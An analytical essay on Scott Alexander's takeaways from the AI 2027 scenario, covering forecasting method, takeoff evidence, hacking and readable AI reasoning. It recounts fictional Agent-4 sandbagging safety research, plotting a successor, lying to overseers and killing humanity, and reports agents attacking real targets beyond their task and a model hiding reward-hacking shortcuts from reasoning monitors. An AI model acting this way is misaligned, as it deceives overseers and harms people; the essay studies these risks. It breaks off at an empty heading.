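# Scott Alexander's "My Takeaways From AI 2027" and scenario writing as a forecasting method

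## The post and the scenario it came from

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, published *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 8 April 2025. Five days earlier, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project had released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence might overtake human ability before the end of 2027. Alexander had helped write the story, and his post lists ten subjects on which that work changed his mind, from computer hacking to charisma, with a few paragraphs of argument for most of them.

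Alexander told readers that the opinions were his alone and that the rest of the team did not necessarily endorse them. The warning matters because he switches between "we" and "I". In the section on automation, he gives the team's view that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, could retool the economy in about a year, but says he is sceptical. Elsewhere he suggests that people who worry about safety should perhaps join AI companies instead of leaving them, and adds that he has not checked the idea with anyone who knows better. The last section is mostly questions. So the ten takeaways do not all carry the same weight, and some are not forecasts.

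Alexander also used the post to point readers to five research supplements that the team had published alongside the story. They cover computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, the goals AIs might acquire, and security. He thought many people had missed them, and that they turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

### The authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, led the project. In 2021 he had written a shorter forecast of the same kind, "What 2026 Looks Like", and Alexander opened his announcement of the new scenario by praising how well the earlier one had aged. The other main authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. On its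 *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project credits these four with the content of the scenario and both its endings.

Alexander is listed second on the title page, but he was a part-time volunteer who joined in October 2024. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he could take no credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing and publicity. He compared his appearance beside Kokotajlo on a podcast to that of a concerned Hollywood actor next to an expert on famine. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that Alexander spent much less time on the project than any of the other four. But he added that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging, and that this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

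Alexander wrote the post as a well-informed outsider who had spent about six months absorbing the forecasters' reasoning. It is good evidence of which arguments persuaded him, but it adds little independent evidence that the forecasts were right, since he took most of them from the forecasters themselves.

### How they wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the work went on for another nine months. The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the result away and began again.

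Between drafts of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises in which eight to fourteen people spend four hours acting out the development of human-level AI. According to the scenario's foreword, about 25 of these exercises informed the story, along with comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, the last point at which the team felt their predictions were anywhere near robust. The games varied widely from there. Some governments never realized what was happening, some AIs obeyed their makers and others did not, and a few games ended in a world war. The second half of *AI 2027* is best read as one run out of many that the team had watched.

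The AI 2027 team first wrote the ending they found most plausible, a bad one, and later wrote a hopeful ending from the same starting point. Lifland gave several reasons for adding it, including that the team wanted to see which decisions separated success from failure and worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried for a while to write a good ending in which humanity had more than two or three months to make its AI safe, but gave up because they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The good ending they published therefore needs several strokes of luck, and they say they do not recommend it as a plan.

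According to Lifland, the story relied on some supplements more than others. Dean did most of the work on computing power early, and the authors used his numbers directly in the text. They also wrote down a range of hypotheses about the AIs' goals, which became the goals supplement, and put the most likely one into the story, though Lifland recalled giving it only a 10 or 20% chance. The timelines and takeoff papers came later. The takeoff work helped to space out the milestones, but both papers mostly explained reasoning that had already shaped the story, since moving the whole plot by a year or two would have taken too much rewriting.

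That weakens Alexander's description somewhat. The year in the title started as Kokotajlo's own judgement in 2024, not as a result from the timelines model. The model later lent it some support. Its two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. But Lifland, who helped build the model, put his own median at 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something.

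### The plot

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its AI agents mainly to write code and help with AI research. By early 2026, these agents have made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, which means it is quicker to find methods that get more out of the same computing hardware. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the company's best model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The theft puts China within a few months of the lead.

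In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder. It no longer has to write out all its reasoning in words. Some of its reasoning passes from step to step as internal numbers that people cannot read, which AI 2027 calls neuralese. AIs now do most of the work of making the next AI. Algorithmic progress runs at four times the human rate in March, ten times in June and about fifty times in September, and superintelligence arrives in December.

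The September model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, which tests the new model, finds that random noise makes copies of Agent-4 better at some safety research, as if the model had been using its intelligence to do that research badly. When the company's human safety researchers learn of this and other warning signs, they write a memo, and in October someone leaks it to the *New York Times*. The government and the company form a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

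*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) splits into two endings when the committee votes, six to four in both. In the "race" ending, it votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials, fills special economic zones with robot factories and reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, the AI that the two sides have jointly built kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the private channel between copies of Agent-4, catches them in contradictory lies, shuts the model down and trains a replacement that reasons in readable English. Humans stay in control, though control rests mainly with a small group of technology executives and government officials.

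### The most likely year and the middle year

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, or close to the most likely, which is a weaker claim than expecting it that year.

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The mode is the year with the largest share, and the median is the date by which the total reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 51% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the shares through 2029 add up to 49%, so the median falls in early 2030. This person thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also thinks there is an 82% chance that the event will happen in some other year.

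Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, with the median later than the mode. *MIRI's Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains why. A war, a tariff on chips or a strict new law can delay AI for a long time, but even a hardware breakthrough can speed it up only by a limited amount. Harms added that repeatedly writing the most plausible next step produces a story in which nothing goes wrong, a mistake people also make when planning building projects.

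Lifland has since granted much of this. He said an author who always writes the likeliest month will leave out a wild event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, such an event has about a 63% chance of happening at least once. He thought the team should probably have included more surprises, though critics would have seized on each one as far-fetched.

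At publication, the authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were all later than 2027, the year it arrives in the story. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 since late 2022, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. Lifland's was 2031. Both men used AGI to mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they now call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and also expected automation to go more slowly than in the story. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because it would have been "annoying to change".

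He suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures the team could imagine. The label was loose because the team had no single shared forecast, but it fits the made-up numbers above quite well. In that example, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 23%, so a story set in that year is faster than 77% of the possibilities.

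Many readers and several newspapers missed the distinction. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode with a new median and reported the whole gap as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project published a correction in January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. A month later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed the work. They use that term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone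 than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

### The ten lessons

Six of Alexander's lessons depend on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from automating coding to superintelligence. This takes nine months in the scenario.

- AI could reach superintelligence in about a year by improving its own algorithms, with little help from new hardware.
- The months before one country gets there are dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose for good has a reason to do something drastic.
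- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, will be too far behind the leading companies' systems to act as a check on them.
- Safety will depend on a few people inside the companies, because public campaigns and new laws take longer than the takeoff does.
- Superintelligence could then automate the physical economy very quickly, though this is the lesson Alexander himself doubts.
- Governments are likely to give it special economic zones, where factories can go up without the usual regulations.

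The other four could be right even if AI improves slowly.

- Hacking will frighten governments before AI-made bioweapons do.
- Whether AIs think and talk to one another in words that people can read may decide whether people keep control of them.
- A superintelligence could probably become more persuasive than any human being, although the team predicted this only weakly and little in the story hangs on it.
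- Life after superintelligence will depend on which inventions come first, such as lie detectors that work or forecasts much better than any human's.

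## How fast AI could improve, and what follows if it is fast

### The case for a takeoff in software alone

People who doubt a fast takeoff usually name two bottlenecks. AI progress needs computing power, or compute, and companies can add chips only as fast as factories make them. Changing the economy needs new buildings, permits and supply chains, which also take years. Anyone who takes both limits seriously expects the takeoff to last decades, as slightly better AI automates a little more of the economy, including some chip-making, and the extra chips make AI slightly better again.

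The *AI 2027* team disputed that chip supply limits AI progress, because better algorithms also improve AI. Alexander credited them with about half of AI scaling since 2020. If AIs took over the search for better algorithms and greatly sped it up, AI could keep improving through a year with no new chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity.

Alexander used a short calculation to show the size of the effect. He assumed that half of a normal year's progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI would improve 10 × 0.5 = 5 times as fast as usual.

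The answer depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms supply half of normal progress. If they supply only a quarter, the same tenfold speedup makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast as normal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that some estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. It adds that much of the measured gain may come from better training data, or from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. Dependence on scale would weaken Alexander's calculation most, because his example assumes that scale doesn't grow.

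Readers of Astral Codex Ten also argued over the factor of ten. One objected that nobody can assume a tenfold gain in efficiency is easy to find. Another pointed out that AI research had already improved efficiency by orders of magnitude in a decade, and thought people should take the possibility of more seriously. But researchers made those discoveries while their supply of compute was growing quickly, so we can't tell from that record how many they would make without new chips.

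The sceptics' main counter-argument is that researchers have to test a new algorithm before they know whether it works, and tests use chips. Denain and Wu describe how companies use compute for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never release, all before the final training run. Even brilliant AIs doing research might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. Smarter AIs could choose their experiments better, but then the speedup would start only once AIs were better than human researchers.

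Alexander thought this objection was partly right but went too far. The team had listed ways intelligence helps even when compute is fixed, such as the same researchers thinking faster. They had also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander claimed that these small boosts compound, and that "when you game it out" superintelligence arrives in about a year.

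The survey is weak evidence for so strong a conclusion. The researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had been in, and "somewhat faster" could describe either a takeoff or a modest improvement. Suppose AI help produces a 10% gain, the resulting better AI adds 8%, and each later gain is also four fifths of the one before. The gains would then add up to only 50%. If each gain were larger than the one before, progress would keep accelerating until something else stopped it. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which tends to make each gain smaller.

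Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the fall in solar prices, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated it. He also argued that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration, but less than six weeks later a report from inside one of the leading companies found signs of it.

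### What METR found at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based the estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores that Epoch publishes. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of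 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025.

These figures are less certain than they look. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% guess. Outsiders therefore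 have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, although they can still dispute the index.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. In Alexander's sum, if compute keeps growing normally and contributes its usual 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5 instead of their usual 0.5 to reach a total of 2, so they must improve three times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, arrived at a similar range of two to three times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She then assumed that research labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Because ideas get harder to find, she thought the true figure might now be about ten, equivalent to every researcher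 at Anthropic doing ten days' work in one.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff had reported a speedup close to that, about twelvefold. But it is uncertain how much faster overall progress becomes when researchers work faster. In a July 2026 note, METR guessed that researchers working about 3.5 times as fast would be enough to double the pace of overall progress.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's numbers a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, in proportional terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That was five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. The result surprised them badly. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's.

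They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. Continuing the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending the staff's reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, gave a median of February 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

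The agreement among the methods is less impressive than it seems, because most of them rely on the same few figures from Anthropic and METR. The forecasters also could not settle on why their old model had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

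### Other explanations for the speedup

Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause but had not ruled out compute for experiments. He used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which

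software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If Anthropic's experiment compute had grown to twice the level its trend predicted, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast in Greenblatt's model, even with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more chips, since their ideas are of little use until tested. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimated that AI's share of the acceleration was below 50% (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026).

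This is the bottleneck the sceptics described, and there is now data on it. An acceleration that needs a growing supply of chips for experiments is good evidence that AI helps research, but weak evidence that a takeoff could happen with a fixed amount of hardware. A company can shift chips from serving customers to research only until it has none left to shift.

Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic employees' reports of their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI helping as much as if employees did everything, meetings included, four times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a factor of seven to explain most of METR's result. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold acceleration has an effect of 7^0.55, or about 2.9, which losing 91% of experiment compute would cancel out. Anthropic's researchers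 should therefore prefer losing 90% of that compute to losing their AI, and Tadepalli doubted that they would. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of team compute to have its latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies a labor acceleration of only about 1.3 times, though this excludes whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing.

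The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested a simpler explanation for the jump. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and then held steady. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Perhaps the same training method reached Anthropic a year later, and AI coding assistants contributed little. Tadepalli noted that Google DeepMind, which many people had written off, caught up in public benchmarks during 2026, although its internal models were supposed to be weaker. This also fits poorly with runaway self-improvement.

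These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. Anthropic's index should continue in a straight line at its new slope if the cause was a one-off improvement in training, but should keep getting steeper if self-improvement is compounding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares shapes like these, including a straight line, a line with a single break, and an exponential curve. But a steepening curve alone would not settle the argument between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project, because a large increase in experiment chips could also produce one. The argument would be settled if Anthropic's pace climbed well past two while its experiment compute grew no faster than before. If the pace levels off, or rises only when experiment compute does, Naam and Tadepalli have the stronger case. The arrival of SAR in 2027 would not settle the argument, because the straight-line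 forecast reaches it by then without any further acceleration.

Superintelligence might not follow soon after SAR. Tadepalli noted that many people with later forecasts expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to need data from outside AI research, such as examples of good work in fields where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right. METR's report covers progress inside an AI company, so it has no bearing on that step.

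### Open models and desperate rivals

If the takeoff is fast, even a small lag becomes a serious problem. Alexander wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were a year or two ahead of the best open models, and he expected the gap to persist. If the takeoff lasts 12 months and open models lag by 18, then when it ends they will be where the leaders were six months before it began, useless as a check on superintelligence. If they lag by only six months, they will be halfway through the takeoff and may already be doing serious research.

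In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models lagged the leading ones by about three months on average, a much shorter gap than Alexander's. That figure covers only models the public can use, and the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves, so the real gap is larger. Still, a lag of well under a year rules out the simplest version of the lesson.

But a competitor slightly behind in time can be far behind in ability. In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress accelerates from four to ten to fifty times the human rate, so three months at each speed gives the leader 12, 30 and then 150 months of ordinary progress. A competitor three months behind at the end is missing the last 150 months of that progress, or more than twelve years. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lag amounts to only about six months of ordinary progress, and open models remain a reasonable check.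 So the lesson holds only if the takeoff gets close to the speeds in the story.

The lag may also grow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Governments worried about hacking may also restrict open models.

A government that is about to fall behind has more drastic options than a software company. Alexander compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons because it could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or overrule every rival. A country that expects its enemy to get such a weapon next year can surrender or gamble on destroying the programme. The country in front is tempted to use its lead before it disappears. Alexander thought China might consider military strikes on American data centres if America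 were on course to get superintelligence three months sooner. He also saw a chance that both sides would understand the danger early enough to agree on a joint project, but left readers to judge how likely that was.

The history Alexander drew on is more reassuring than the logic. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but America did not do it. The Soviet Union did not surrender or attack, and it built its own bomb by 1949. It could catch up because the American lead lasted four years and America had few bombs. An AI takeoff lasting months would leave a rival far less time to catch up.

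In *My Response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued against the idea of a decisive lead. In the story, the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely change. Buterin argued that other people would have strong AI too, and that even the second-strongest could be used to build defences, such as better protection against disease and software that is harder to hack. If he is right, coming second is survivable and the reason to strike first mostly disappears. This could work even with a large gap in ability, because defenders do not need to match the attacker in everything. But they need time to install their defences in hospitals and buildings as well as in computers, and they would have little of it in a very fast takeoff.

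### Factories, charisma and lie detectors

Alexander trusted his co-authors least on how much a superintelligence could build in its first year. Their model for rapid automation was Willow Run, the bomber plant that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing one bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government backing, good managers, and its own factories and workers. Alexander expected a superintelligence to get all of these. Investors would rush to fund it, a government racing China would not dare to delay it, and OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined. The team reasoned that if 1940s bureaucrats needed three years, a superintelligence could do it in one.

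The figure of one year does not follow from the Willow Run story, though. Ford was also building a bomber that another company had already designed, while the superintelligences would begin with humanoid robots and automated laboratories. George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, made the practical objection in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), his July 2026 attack on *AI 2040*, a later scenario by the same team. He listed wrong parts, chips that warp in the oven, three weeks by boat from China and three months to make a chip. Human thinking speed causes few of these delays, so faster thinking would not remove most of them. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten said that demand for robot arms depends on how many things they make more cheaply than people do, though a military programme could ignore that.

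The same reasoning leads to special economic zones. When superintelligences run in data centres and the rest of the economy has hardly changed, a government can give them desert land to fill with factories. Alexander expected the first stage to use existing car plants, perhaps with small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit. The zones would get around permits and planning law, but would not shorten Hotz's three months per chip.

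A superintelligence might also talk people into helping. Alexander uses the bell curve to argue that superhuman persuasion is possible. If there were a hard limit on running speed just above what people can do, many good runners would cluster near it. But Usain Bolt is almost alone at the top, which suggests that his speed reflects how many humans there are to draw from rather than a physical limit. Charisma seems to work the same way, with a few people such as Bill Clinton far ahead of everyone else, so the limit on charisma is probably higher than their level.

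Readers disputed how far this argument holds. One replied that skill at a game such as chess has a ceiling, because near-perfect play leaves nothing more to learn. Others pointed out that ships and cars go far beyond the human range, though they are not extreme versions of humans. The bell curve makes it unlikely that Clinton is the best possible persuader, but we can't infer from it whether the limit is slightly or far above him. Persuasion, unlike running, also depends on another person, who can walk away or ask another AI for advice.

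Experiments so far suggest that AI models can be trained to be more persuasive, as Alexander assumed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate. Shifting opinions in a short conversation is still far short of gaining enough influence to run a country.

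The first invention in Alexander's last lesson is the lie detector. One that worked on people could make the deal between America and China much easier, since each side could check whether the other meant it. Officials might still get around it by hiding the real plan from their president, who would then take the test. A lie detector for AIs would help even more with safety, if people could trust the AIs that had built and tested it. Alexander also wondered about AIs that commit to a treaty by editing each other's weights so that both want to keep it. This might end war, or it might lock everyone into a regime nobody had intended.

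## Hacking, readable AI reasoning and who can check the companies

### Why hacking comes first

Alexander's lesson about hacking doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, so the events of 2026 already tested it. He expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did. AI was improving especially quickly at coding, and hacking uses the same skills. Hacking also requires no lab supplies or bomb-making chemicals. There are more hackers than would-be terrorists, so more people are ready to misuse a better tool.

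For these reasons, governments may notice hacking first, even if AI learns to hack and to help with bioweapons at the same time. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-1 is good at hacking by late 2025 and could also give terrorists substantial help with bioweapons. But when OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February 2027, officials are most interested in its hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at this than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work in parallel. AI then rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

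In reality, Anthropic took precautions in the opposite order, against weapons first and hacking second. In May 2025, a month after Alexander's post, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. In April 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, and gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws first. In the scenario, OpenBrain first holds back a model as too dangerous in January 2027, nine months later than Anthropic did.

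That summer, AI agents attacked real targets while researchers were testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in August that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Alexander had pictured people using AI to hack, but these agents attacked real targets without anyone asking them to, which makes hacking a problem of control as well as misuse.

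By December, governments were alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and hacking. Eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

### What governments did about it

Alexander predicted intense pressure on governments to step in. The pressure came, but the American response has been mild. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The companies' promises are voluntary and include independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems by accident, according to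 The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

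Alexander thought AI companies would not be fully nationalised but would be treated like uranium miners and Middle Eastern fertiliser factories, which stay in private hands while governments watch them closely. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 partly fits, because the government treated a private company's model as a matter of national security. When Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But the dispute began before Mythos Preview and was not about hacking. The Pentagon was also punishing Anthropic for refusing to sell on its terms, rather than guarding against sales to the wrong customers, which is why governments watch fertiliser factories.

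The prediction that governments would restrict open models has the least support so far. The reasoning is sound, since a company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and cut off anyone who misuses it, but nobody can recall published weights. Alexander expected restrictions unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train their models to hack. But the White House accord does not limit publishing weights, and all its signatories are American. For now, open models' lag behind closed ones provides some of the protection that restrictions would, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before everyone has an AI that can find them. Mowshowitz warned that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. If open models catch up, governments will have more reason to restrict them.

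Alexander also expected the hacking scare to hurt people who want to pause AI, because nobody would want to let "China's army of auto-hackers" get ahead. Yet calls to slow down grew during 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two essays under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alexander's argument is strongest against a pause by one country alone. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, proposes a verified deal between America and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it. This would hold back both countries' hackers, so fear of China's hackers becomes a reason to support such a deal. Alexander underestimated the campaigners, but he may have been right about governments, since the White House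 chose to press ahead.

Alexander's hopeful prediction was that hacking would force governments to write rules before AI could make bioweapons. A company could apply the accord's controls and audits to biology too, but it is free to ignore them. California's binding law on advanced AI dates from September 2025, before Mythos Preview, so the hacking scare did not prompt it. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 suggest that AI may be able to help with bioweapons before the rules are in place.

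### Neuralese and the price of English

The two endings of *AI 2027* differ partly because of how the AIs think. In the race ending, they reason and talk to one another in neuralese. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to an AI that reasons in English, which makes it less capable but lets the company read what it is planning.

Neuralese is appealing because it could carry much more information than ordinary language. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes thousands of numbers through a stack of layers. Only the chosen token carries information from the late layers back to the early ones for the next step. If the model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one of those thousands of numbers. Neuralese would send the whole set of numbers back, which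 the AI Futures Project estimated could transmit over 1,000 times as much information. AIs could also pass these numbers to each other, which Alexander compared to sending mental states by email.

In April 2025, keeping to English probably put the companies at very little disadvantage. As far as the AI Futures Project knew, no leading company had put neuralese in its best models, and the team guessed that it slowed training too much. When a model learns from existing text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the earlier words are already there. With neuralese, it has to work out the internal numbers for each step before it can start the next, which wastes computing power. The team expected neuralese to become much more worthwhile by April 2027, as techniques improved and companies did more of their training after the first stage of learning from existing text.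 A company that kept to English would start to fall behind rivals using neuralese only at that point.

In return, the company gets an AI that weaker and more trustworthy AIs can watch. Alexander suggested that models like GPT-4, which are too dumb to plot, could read the reasoning and messages. In *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, OpenBrain first builds Safer-1, which still has the wrong goals but is under control because people can follow its thinking. Alexander also left open the possibility that the technology behind neuralese might produce simple AIs that can translate it.

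English is only useful for this if the model writes what it is really thinking. The AI Futures Project warned that companies might train models to make their reasoning look nice, and that AIs might then learn to hide messages in harmless-looking text. In October 2026, Google described a small step in that direction. In one small training run that did not produce a public model, it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that the model's talk of shortcuts fell by 61% while signs of them in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

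Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Even at the end, the penalised model openly mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading. But a fall in suspicious remarks is not evidence of better behaviour if training has discouraged those remarks.

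Alexander hoped that researchers considering neuralese would recognise it as the decision that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. Google's accident suggests that there may be no such decision, because a company can make an AI's reasoning less honest without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described readable reasoning as a useful but possibly fragile safeguard, and asked developers to consider how their choices might damage it. In tests during 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI, including readable reasoning, were weakening, some faster than expected.

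### Ten people on the inside

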